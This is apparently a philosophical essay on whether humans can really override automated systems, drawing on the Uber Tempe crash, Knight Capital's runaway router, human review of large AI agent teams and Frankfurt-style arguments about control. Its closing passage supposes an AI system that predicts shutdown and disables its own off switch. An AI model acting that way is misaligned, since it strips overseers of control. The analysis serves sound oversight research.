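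Noticing someone also begins differently from braking. Vetter and Jaster observe that we exercise perceptual abilities when there is something to perceive, whether or not we try. The operator could not have tried to notice this particular pedestrian before she knew of her, but she could have tried to look at the road. This makes her unlike Betty, who can do nothing to wake herself up, and she was not a pure case of an averted attempt. But the pedal alone did not give her the specific ability to override, because she did not know she needed to stop the car until it was too late to do so.

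An incident earlier in the trip suggests that she could respond when prompted. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. She might have been quicker in an emergency than in that routine handover, but an alert 0.2 seconds before an impact leaves no time even for a quicker response.

The car was built with a better way to alert the operator. Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. If the operator had then taken 1.7 seconds to brake, the car would have hit the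 pedestrian at about 21 mph instead of 39. With Volvo's automatic braking alone, the car would have avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

### Inattention that an operator can correct

By regulation, the NTSB does not assign blame. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of automated vehicle testing.

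The evidence about the phone is strong. Records show that the operator's account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been dealing with the driving system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no such interaction.

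She could have corrected this inattention. Uber prohibited operators from using phones, and she could have left hers in her bag. By the last second she could no longer stop the car, but that does not excuse her. Whittle discusses a similar case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a drunk driver kills a pedestrian. By that moment the driver cannot do otherwise, but he is still responsible because he was responsible for getting drunk. Mele calls such responsibility "inherited". Similarly, if Ben were a lifeguard who had tied himself to the chair for fun, he would be as helpless as before when the child got into trouble, but now we would blame him.

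Suppose instead that the lifeguard's employer provides a chair whose straps slowly tighten around anyone who sits in it for long. Ben may not notice until he needs to stand up. Most of the blame would then move to the employer, especially if other lifeguards had already got stuck.

Watching a reliable machine may itself leave a person unable to try to intervene. People grow complacent when failures are rare, as they do with AI agents. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and because of it, improving a system can make its supervisor less useful. Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Even a more conscientious operator with no phone might have been thinking about something else when the pedestrian stepped into the road.

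Such a person would be closer to Betty than the actual operator was. Someone whose mind has wandered often doesn't realise it, so nothing prompts her to bring her attention back. She may notice after a while, but she cannot choose when. It would be harsh to blame her for a lapse that the task itself tends to produce, unless she had ignored a way to prevent it. The people who designed the job, and who relied on her attention when they removed other protections, would be more to blame.

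The NTSB calls the operator's 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction, and her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions are compatible, because a dull task can make a television show more tempting without making it irresistible. The task explains part of her behaviour but does not excuse all of it.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 other operators had broken its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. These numbers don't measure how common the problem was, because supervisors seldom checked the video from the cameras that faced the operators, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

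If most people who do a job end up looking away, each may deserve some blame, but an employer who knows this cannot count on any of them to intervene. According to the NTSB, Uber's plan for emergencies assumed that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard in time. The plan has the same weakness as the simple conditional analysis. Perhaps an attentive operator would have stopped the car, just as Betty would raise her arm if she tried, but that does not show that people can stay attentive through a whole shift. Uber could have used its own video to measure how often operators were watching the road.

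Uber had also made attention harder to sustain. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and another to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. A new tablet made recording events simpler, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it. A second person might have seen the pedestrian, or might have discouraged the operator from watching television just by being there.

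When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's safety systems switched on and stopped suppressing emergency braking. It also installed a camera system that detects when the operator has looked away for several seconds, then alerts her and notifies a supervisor. The alert prompts an operator whose mind has wandered and who could not prompt herself, but only if she has also looked away. It might still have come too late in Tempe, where the operator probably needed to look up after about three seconds.

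## Knight Capital: an override slower than the harm

The Tempe operator looked up about a second before the impact, too late to stop the car. An override can also come too late when people notice the problem almost immediately. On 1 August 2012, senior staff at the US stockbroker Knight Capital saw a large volume of share positions building up as the market opened. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop the software responsible and lost over $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

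### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, received "parent" orders from the rest of the firm and sent "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. Its new SMARS code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005 it had also moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once a parent order was filled, and it never retested the function.

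Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and installed it in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades from 212 small parent orders, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It was also short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%.

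Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

The positions that senior staff saw at the opening were in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the ones they were seeing came from. Their monitoring tool fell behind in heavy trading, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits that applied. Knight also had no procedures for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

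In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Only that code had kept the flag from activating Power Peg on those servers, so further orders now set off the same fault there. Undoing the latest change is still a reasonable first guess when a system fails on the day of a launch.

### Four delays and a deadline

An override of this kind is a race, and it succeeds only if:

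> time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time to irreversible harm

Detection ends when someone realises that intervention is needed, and the decision includes working out what to do. The SEC did not say how much of Knight's 45 minutes each step took. Since senior staff noticed the positions at the opening, most of the time probably went on finding the cause and choosing a response. A failed attempt makes the operator decide and act again, and Knight's failed attempt also made the harm grow faster.

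The formula fits Tempe well because a collision happens at a particular moment. Knight's losses accumulated with no single deadline, so we have to ask how much each delay would have cost. A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10 million a minute. In the table, we assume that the trades, the positions and the eventual loss grew at a constant rate.

| Delay before trading stops | Unintended trades | Unwanted positions, long and short | Eventual loss |
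|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 30 seconds | 44,000 | $74 million | $5 million |
| 5 minutes | 440,000 | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Even a five-minute response, quick for a team facing an unfamiliar fault, would have cost about $50 million. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on data left over from a test. To limit the new loss to that amount, staff would have had to complete all four steps in about 44 seconds.

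The loss rate was probably not constant, because the failed fix spread the fault to more servers. If one faulty server ran for the first 20 minutes and eight equally busy ones ran for the other 25, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $10 million. The table may therefore understate how much a quick response would have saved.

### 950 agents and one reviewer

AI agents are creating the same problem in work that used to proceed at a human pace. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is sufficient. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found a new enzyme system in DNA databases. According to Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), the search used around 950 agents and took about 21 hours.

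Suppose all 950 worked at once and each took one consequential action a minute. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action would review two of every 950, or about 0.2%. If she worked for 21 hours without a break, she would review 2,520 actions out of about 1.2 million. Reviewing them all would take 475 people working at the same time.

These assumptions may be too pessimistic. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search of 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, which need not all have run at the same time. If each session lasted an hour, about 44 would have been running at any time, and the reviewer would have seen 4.5% of the actions.

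Another estimate uses the amount of text and does not depend on how many agents ran at once. Constantin reports a total of 215.6 million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes), or about 167,000 a minute. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through roughly 330 tokens in that time, again about 0.2% of the total. The total may include text the agents read as well as text they wrote, so a reviewer might not need to see all of it.

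In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, checked every command and file edit before it ran. A second agent reviewed each task, and a separate monitor reviewed all the actions offline. People did not try to review everything, but the agents filed 19 reports for them to examine.

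There is little direct evidence about how people supervise teams of this size, but some about smaller ones. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers configured agents in advance, planned work with them, watched them run and reviewed the results. Because agents' code is hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers concluded that developers choose "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Twelve of the 17 worked for the researchers' company, and all were experienced, so other users may find supervision harder.

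Asking a person to approve more actions may not help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can therefore make a system less safe. Suppose ten of an agent's 100 actions are dangerous. If a filter sends the reviewer 20 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and she catches 90% of those, she stops about seven. If it sends her all 100 and fatigue reduces her catch rate to 50%, she stops five.

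Fatigue, like other forms of workload, can mask an ability the reviewer still has. But in the first estimate, even a reviewer who never tired would miss 99.8% of the actions.

### Whether speed is a fink or a mask

Knight's staff could disconnect the router throughout, and trying to do so would not have removed that ability, so speed did not act as a fink. Nothing blocked the ability completely either, because staff did eventually stop the trading.

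Some of the delay was due to masks. The mixed account, the slow monitoring tool and the missing procedure kept capable people from responding sooner, and Knight could have fixed all three without hiring anyone more skilled. Assuming Knight lost money at a constant rate, it would have saved about $410 million if these fixes had cut the response time from 45 minutes to five. Most of Knight's loss was therefore probably not due to a basic limit on human speed.

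Suppose Knight had fixed everything else, but an alert operator with a clear display and a clear rule still needed 30 seconds to read a warning and disconnect the router. The firm would still have lost about $5 million, even though nothing interfered with her. Lewis used the fact that dispositions take time to manifest to explain how a fink could interrupt one partway. Here the operator completes her response, but only after the harm has occurred.

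The operator can stop the system but cannot prevent the harm. People easily confuse these two abilities because they call both "being able to override". This case is neither a fink nor a mask, because those defeat a capacity that existed before the attempt, and the operator never had the capacity to prevent the first 30 seconds of trading.

Under Turyn's definition, a mask need only reduce a response, which suggests an objection. If the response is preventing the loss, the router's speed seems to reduce it, much as the air loads did with flight 302's trim wheel.

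The objection works if the speed is unusual. If a router normally sends ten orders a minute and a fault makes it send thousands, the fault masks an ability the operator has. But Knight built SMARS to be fast, and when speed is part of a system's normal operation, it doesn't mask an ability the operator otherwise has. It seems better to follow Kittle and include the circumstances in the description of the ability, so that an operator may be able to prevent losses at ten orders a minute but not at 1,500 trades a second. Neither Turyn nor Kittle discusses cases like this, and someone could still call speed a mask, provided they did not promise that the operator could prevent the harm.

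Knight could have prevented the whole loss that morning. Anyone who had read and understood one of the emails at 8:01 would have had 89 minutes to act before the market opened, but the firm had not made anyone responsible for reading them. By the time senior staff saw the positions, they could only limit the loss.

The speed of an override is easier to assess in advance than a lockout like the one at Warsaw. An engineer can time how long staff take to disconnect a router on a quiet day and multiply that time by the most money the router could lose per minute. The result is a minimum estimate of the loss, because staff facing a real fault would also have to work out what is happening.

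### Ways to win the race

One remedy is a limit that halts trading automatically. The account that held the positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. If the unwanted positions had grown at a constant rate, they would have passed $2 million in 0.8 seconds. Had the limit halted trading then, Knight would have lost about $140,000. The SEC's market access rule already required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond pre-set capital thresholds. The SEC announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under that rule (SEC, 2013). Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

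However, a limit catches only what it measures. Knight also had a control on order prices, but it did not apply to the 212 parent orders, which had arrived before the market opened. The Anthropic paper *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a similar weakness in software that searches DNA databases. The software looks for features that someone has specified in advance, so it misses other anomalies. A human expert might notice them but cannot examine so much data.

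Limits also stop harmless activity. The account at Knight held positions from several sources, so a strict limit might have halted trading on a busy but normal morning and left customers waiting. Designers of aircraft ground spoilers face the same kind of choice, because preventing one error makes another more likely. At Knight the choice seems fairly easy, since a $50 million limit would still have avoided about 99% of the loss.

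Slowing the system down gives people more time to intervene. To keep the loss during a five-minute response below $7.5 million, SMARS would have had to run at about a seventh of its speed, which would be a serious drawback in a router that people use because it is fast.

The most extreme version is to make the system wait for approval before every action. In Baum and Laux's terms, this turns the reviewer from a switch into a gate. She can no longer intervene too late, because nothing happens until she agrees. But if she approves two actions a minute for 950 agents, each agent can act only about once every eight hours. In a 21-hour search, most would complete two or three actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a compromise in which routine work continues inside a declared "envelope" and only certain actions or unusual patterns require review. That could work well if the designers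 know which actions are dangerous.

Making actions reversible gives an operator more time to intervene. If Anthropic's agents had spent five hours on a false lead, the company would have lost some computing time, and its scientists could have rejected the resulting report. The agents in the Fermat experiment had no internet access, and a grader checked the proofs they submitted, so reviewing only 0.2% of their actions is much less worrying than reviewing only 0.2% of the payments that agents send from a bank account. Knight could not simply delete its trades, because they were with other firms and investors, and it had to trade again to get rid of the positions.

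Some actions cannot be made reversible, and others are reversible only for a while. An engineer can restore a deleted database from a backup, but not if the agent has deleted the backup too. An error in a draft is easy to correct until someone makes a decision based on it. For these actions, a limit or a required approval seems more promising than a faster operator.

### Whether a limit set in advance is human control

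If a $2 million limit had stopped the router after 0.8 seconds, no person would have decided to stop it at that moment. A critic could say that the machine would have been controlling itself, and that a limit blocks even an intentional large position, which a person might recognize and allow.

But there seems to be no reason why a person's involvement has to come at the last moment. Someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature while she is asleep. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on decisions they had made before an agent started work. Having a person at the controls also doesn't guarantee that she has meaningful control. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues' *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (2024) includes the argument, in its discussion of autonomous weapons, that a person who presses a "fire" button because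 a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. Abbink and colleagues add that giving a machine more independence can sometimes make it safer.

A limit set in advance can therefore be a form of human control, if the people who set it understand what it will do and have the authority to choose it. They also need to find out when it has stopped something and be able to change it if it is wrong. Knight's $2 million limit did not qualify, because it was not connected to anything that could stop the trading.

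The limit is still not an override, because an override is something an operator does. The difference matters when a problem arises that the limit was not designed to catch. An operator who is also present might notice it, but she will be as slow as before, and a company that calls the limit a "human override" may lead people to expect more of her than she can do.

The classifier in the Fermat experiment is a harder case than a fixed limit. Someone who sets a $2 million limit knows exactly which positions will trigger it, but people who decide to have a classifier judge every command may not be able to predict how it will classify a particular one. They can test it on examples and replace it if it performs badly, but they still have less control over each decision than they would with a fixed limit. They accept this because a fixed limit would miss too much.

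## Frankfurt's standby controller: whether control requires the power to intervene

Someone who sets a limit on a machine in the morning and goes home cannot stop the machine that night. Whether she still controls what it does depends on whether control requires the power to intervene. Moral philosophers have argued over a similar question since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt described a man who stands ready to interfere with another man's decision but never has to.

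Frankfurt attacked the "principle of alternate possibilities", which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have acted differently. Nearly everyone accepted the principle at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects it with everyday excuses such as "I couldn't help it" and "I had no choice". Vihvelin ranks Frankfurt's attack among the most influential arguments in contemporary philosophy in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*.

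### Black and Jones

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) begins with coercion. Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is hardly responsible for the act. But suppose he acts entirely on his earlier decision, although the threat would have been enough to move him. Frankfurt thinks he is then as responsible as if nobody had threatened him. We excuse people who act under coercion because the threat led them to act, not because they lacked an alternative.

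A critic can answer that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and suffered the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide otherwise, he will make Jones decide on that action and perform it. Perhaps Jones's face always twitches before one choice and never before the other, which gives Black time to act. Black might use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Frankfurt lets readers choose whatever method they think would really take away Jones's power to do otherwise.

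Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise. But if he committed murder, it would be strange to excuse him because of Black, whose presence made no difference to what happened. Many philosophers conclude that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. In ordinary coercion, whatever makes an action unavoidable also brings it about. Here, Black makes the action unavoidable, but Jones's own reasons bring it about.

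*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs an early sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could give or withhold that sign, so he had at least a slight alternative. But if the sign is a facial twitch that Jones cannot control, its mere possibility does little to explain why he is responsible for a murder.

### The ability that Black leaves alone

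Whittle quotes philosophers who treat abilities as dispositions to succeed and who give a different answer. Michael Fara holds that Black only stands ready to mask Jones's ability to do otherwise. Jones is still disposed to do otherwise if he tries, just as wood in a vacuum chamber is still disposed to burn. Michael Smith mostly agrees, while Kadri Vihvelin calls Black a fink. On all three views Jones can do otherwise throughout, so his case doesn't threaten the principle. It refutes only the simple conditional analysis, because Jones would not do otherwise even if he tried.

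Whittle accepts that Jones keeps a general ability to do otherwise, since in most circumstances where Jones might try, nobody like Black is present. But Jones lacks the specific ability to do otherwise with Black there, because Black would defeat every attempt. She thinks the specific ability is the relevant one, as it was for Ben, the swimmer tied to a chair while a child drowned. Clarke's 2009 objection also closely fits Black's case. Neither Black's presence nor what Black would do is up to Jones, so whether Jones exercises his general ability isn't up to him either.

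Clarke reports Vihvelin's argument that determinism is nothing like having a bodyguard who follows you about, ready to thwart any attempt to oppose his wishes. But Jones seems to be in that position. He has what it takes to do otherwise, which Vihvelin calls narrow ability, but his surroundings are too unfriendly for him to have the wide ability as well.

Smith replies that Black is only a "standby cause" with no effects in the actual circumstances, so we may ignore him when judging what Jones can do. Whittle answers with an oven whose "on" switch triggers a built-in self-destruct mechanism. The oven cannot heat food, even if nobody ever switches it on and the mechanism stays inactive. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* supports her with cases of interveners who stand ready to help. If a helper who has not yet done anything can affect what a person can do, it is hard to justify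 ignoring Black.

The defenders could reply that responsibility requires only the general ability to do otherwise. Whittle responds with a case in which Black leaves a device in Jones's brain permanently and programs it with every decision he wants Jones to make. By coincidence, Jones always makes the same decision himself. He now lacks even the general ability to do otherwise, because the device is part of his normal circumstances, but Whittle still finds him responsible. She admits that she has not ruled out every ability to do otherwise that responsibility might require, but the defenders would have to find one.

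### Sally's two cars

If Jones is responsible, he presumably had some kind of control over what he did. *Responsibility and Control* (1982), an early response to Frankfurt, used "control" for the power that Jones lacks, so it concluded that responsibility need not require control. In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead distinguished two kinds of control, using the example of a driving lesson.

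Sally steers an ordinary car to the right, though she could have steered left. Now suppose she steers exactly the same way in a driving-school car with dual controls. Her instructor is happy for her to turn right and does nothing, but if she had shown any sign of going another way, he would have used his own controls to send the car right. Fischer and Ravizza say that she has guidance control in both cars, but has regulative control only in the ordinary car, where she has the power to make the car go somewhere else. They hold that responsibility requires only guidance control.

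Guidance control requires that the mechanism leading to the action, such as Sally's own deliberation, respond to reasons in a broad enough range of circumstances, and that the mechanism be her own. An agoraphobic who sees that he ought to go out and help someone, but cannot make himself do it, fails the first condition. A person acting on brainwashing fails the second. To apply the first condition to Sally, we ask what she would try to do if the reasons were different, ignoring the instructor's power to intervene. If she would have tried to turn left on seeing a child in the road to the right, her deliberation responds to reasons, even though the instructor would have overruled her.

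### Control without an override

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends guidance control to machines by treating a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. The paper is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that such weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what this meant. Some scholars thought it required a person to decide shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a person's presence is not enough for control and is not always necessary.

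They propose two necessary conditions. The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracking depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good record does not establish it. They describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It relied on snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

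The second condition is tracing. At least one person who helps design or use the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her to account for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements.

Neither condition mentions a stop button. The system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and people can make tracking easier by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists. By the same reasoning, a packing robot that shuts down whenever someone opens the gate of its cage could be under human control even if its stop button did not work.

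Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or send it out at night when farmers are at home. They can also limit its range and program it to deactivate after an hour. Wood argues that such careful limits make the weapon an extension of its users' will, much as a thermostat is.

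Wood also uses the thermostat to object to the tracking condition. It keeps an office at 72°F even when a colleague is coming whose medical condition requires a warmer room. The thermostat cannot respond to that moral reason, but the person who set it still controls it and has used that control badly. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a commander can control a weapon in a deliberate, unlawful attack if it responds to the reasons she actually has. They could say something similar about a thermostat and its forgetful owner.

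Both accounts have a more serious limitation. Wood assumes that the weapon will deactivate on time "absent some mechanical malfunction", and tracking requires the system to keep responding as people intended. People install overrides largely for the times when it does not. Knight Capital's router responded to nobody's reasons for 45 minutes, and its staff needed a way to stop it. Guidance control describes a system that is working as it should. Once the system has gone wrong, the important question is whether anyone has regulative control, the power to bring about a different outcome.

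### A commander's order

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) models a commander's control on regulative control. He was answering the argument that nobody is responsible when an autonomous weapon does wrongful harm, because nobody controls what it does. Roughly, on his account, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave a certain order and would not happen if she did not. Suppose a weapon would kill bystanders if she sent it into a crowded town, and nobody would die if she kept it in its crate. She then controls whether bystanders die, even if she cannot predict which ones.

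Frankfurt's case suggests a difficulty for Himmelreich's test. Suppose a commander freely orders a launch, but her deputy would have launched the weapon if she had refused. The bystanders die either way, so she fails the test, even though the deputy did nothing. Himmelreich sets such cases aside. He offers his test as sufficient for control, not necessary, so he need not conclude that she is innocent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can hold her responsible more directly, because neither of their conditions depends on what the deputy would have done.

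Like Wood's users, Himmelreich's commander doesn't need an override, because she can prevent the deaths before the launch. A factory manager can likewise prevent the robot from hurting anyone today by leaving the packing line switched off, but once the arm is swinging towards a worker, he may have no power to prevent the injury. We therefore need to specify an outcome and a time when we say that someone has regulative control, and for an override that time begins when something goes wrong.

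### The supervisor in Black's place

The supervisor of an automated system is in Black's position, though Frankfurt was interested in Jones. She lets the system act by itself as long as it does what she wants, and is ready to step in if it starts to do something else. When she doesn't need to step in, her control consists only in the fact that she would have done so if needed.

Black has this kind of control because, in Frankfurt's example, he is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide, the twitch comes early enough, and whatever he does will work. If Black instead planned to use a potion and, unknown to him, the bottle contained water, Jones would still commit the murder for his own reasons and Black would still be satisfied. Nobody watching could see any difference, but Black would no longer control what Jones does and would only be lucky that Jones wants the same thing.

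The driving lesson allows the same change. This table adds a version in which someone has disconnected the instructor's controls.

| Person | Steers the car | Could make it go another way |
|---|---|---|
| Sally in an ordinary car | Yes | Yes |
| Sally, with an instructor ready to overrule her | Yes | No |
| Instructor with working controls | No | Yes |
| Instructor with disconnected controls | No | No |

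A supervisor with a working stop button is like the instructor whose controls work. If pressing the button cuts its own circuit, she is like the instructor whose controls someone has disconnected. She then has no regulative control over the robot, even if it has packed faultlessly for ten years. She also lacks the guidance control that Sally has, because she isn't steering.

A follower of Fara, Smith or Vihvelin might say that the relay leaves the supervisor's ability intact, just as Black leaves Jones's. Her skill does survive, and perhaps the machine's disposition to halt does too. But the defenders wanted Jones's ability to support a judgement about his responsibility, whereas the supervisor's was supposed to stop an arm. Whittle's oven is a closer comparison, because a built-in device defeats it at the moment of use. We also cannot ignore whatever would defeat the supervisor's standing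 by, since that is her whole contribution. Black is easier to ignore when we judge Jones, because he contributes nothing to what Jones does.

The robot might still be under meaningful human control through its designers, if it tracks their reasons and they understand what they have built. A company could then truthfully claim that humans control the robot, although the person at the console does not. Visitors who heard the claim and saw her sitting there would probably think that she controls it.

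### Who answers for a dead button

Suppose the arm swings towards a colleague and the supervisor presses the button at once, but the relay trips and the colleague is hurt. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, discusses a paramedic who is handcuffed to a streetlight and watches someone suffocate. The handcuffs mask his ability to help, and he is not to blame. Turyn holds that a mask excuses someone only if it actually interferes and the person is not responsible for it. Black's presence therefore does not excuse Jones, and a lifeguard who tied himself to his chair is not excused either. The relay is a fink rather than a mask, but the same reasoning seems to apply. The supervisor has an excuse unless she arranged for the relay or negligently let it stay.

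It is harder to judge a supervisor who sees the arm coming and decides not to press the button, unaware that it is dead. She seems not to be responsible for her colleague's injury, though she may be responsible for not trying to prevent it. Her decision was as bad as it would have been with a working button, but her colleague would have been hurt whatever she decided. Fischer and Ravizza reach the same conclusion about a man who decides not to swim out to a drowning child, not knowing that sharks would have stopped him. Frankfurt's reasoning might suggest that the supervisor is as responsible for the injury as if the button had worked, because its being dead played no part in her decision. But Jones's case is different from hers because he actually commits the murder.

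Blame for the injury may then belong to whoever designed or accepted the arrangement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven develop this idea with the example of a pilot "locked-in" by a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision. Before taking charge, he should have checked whether he would be able to act as he should with the system, or had someone check for him. If he could have done so and did not, he is responsible because of that failure. But no pilot can inspect everything, so he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who are responsible if they fail him. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

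How much the supervisor should have checked depends on the lockout. A quick test would have exposed the relay, so a supervisor who skipped a required test shares the blame. Routine tests wouldn't reveal the speed lockout, so most of the blame for it falls on the people who chose the rule, or who knew about it and didn't warn her.

Tracing can also fail to identify anyone responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap when programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both kinds of understanding. A factory could have the same problem if the contractor who fitted the relay assumed the manager would warn people, while the manager believed the button worked. The gap may be only partial, though, because a manager who could easily have asked the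 contractor may be to blame for not asking.

### Safety is a separate question

Tracing responsibility after an accident does not undo the colleague's injury. Conversely, a system that nobody can override may be safer than one that somebody can. Suppose one robot goes dangerously wrong in 1 shift in 1,000, and its supervisor stops it nine times out of ten, so it endangers people in 1 shift in 10,000. A second robot goes wrong in only 1 shift in 20,000, but its stop button does not work. The second robot endangers people half as often, although its supervisor has no control over it.

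This comparison depends on knowing how often the second robot goes wrong. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000, the factory would need about 60,000 shifts without a failure, or nearly 55 years at three shifts a day. If the estimate is wrong and the second robot fails as often as the first, it is ten times as dangerous, because nothing stops it. A finkish override gives none of the protection that a working one gives against faults in the machine and errors in the estimate, and it may lead people to stand closer to the arm than they would if they knew there was no override.

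Tracing can contribute to safety if someone does it early enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to help assign blame after harm occurs, but also to ensure that people along the chain are able and motivated to prevent it. For the packing robot, that would mean finding someone who understands what the relay does and has the authority to remove it, before anyone works beside the arm.

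## An AI system that can affect its own off switch

Once a technician has pulled the relay out of the packing robot, it stays out. An AI system is harder to make safe if it can predict when someone will switch it off and can act on its own off switch. It might disable the switch in some circumstances and leave it alone in others, so nobody can fix the problem simply by removing a faulty part.

### Killer yellow

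Lewis noticed that some dispositions come in pairs, such as a yellow disc's disposition to cause a sensation of yellow and a viewer's disposition to have that sensation. One partner can lose its disposition while the other keeps its own. *Finkish Dispositions* illustrates this with "killer yellow", a shade that Saul Kripke imagined in unpublished lectures. Because of a quirk in our nerves, anyone who saw it would die instantly. No disc of that shade could give anyone a sensation of yellow, which is a problem for theories on which being yellow is being disposed to cause such sensations. Lewis answers that the disc keeps its disposition, but never causes the sensation because any viewer would lose his.

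An operator's power to switch a system off has a partner too, the system's disposition to comply. If the system would stop complying as soon as she gave the command, an inspector who examined only the operator and her console might find nothing wrong, since she would know the command and the console would send it. Lewis did not discuss machines that stop obeying, but on his account she would have power over the system as it would be if it had gone on complying. That power would not help her switch off the system she has.

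An AI system that can affect its own off switch is like Lewis's sorcerer, who watches the glass and will change it if anything strikes it. The relay in the packing robot responds only to a current, but a system that expects a shutdown could act before anyone reaches for the switch. Whether it would do so depends on what it stands to gain, and a simple game shows how to calculate that.

### The off-switch game

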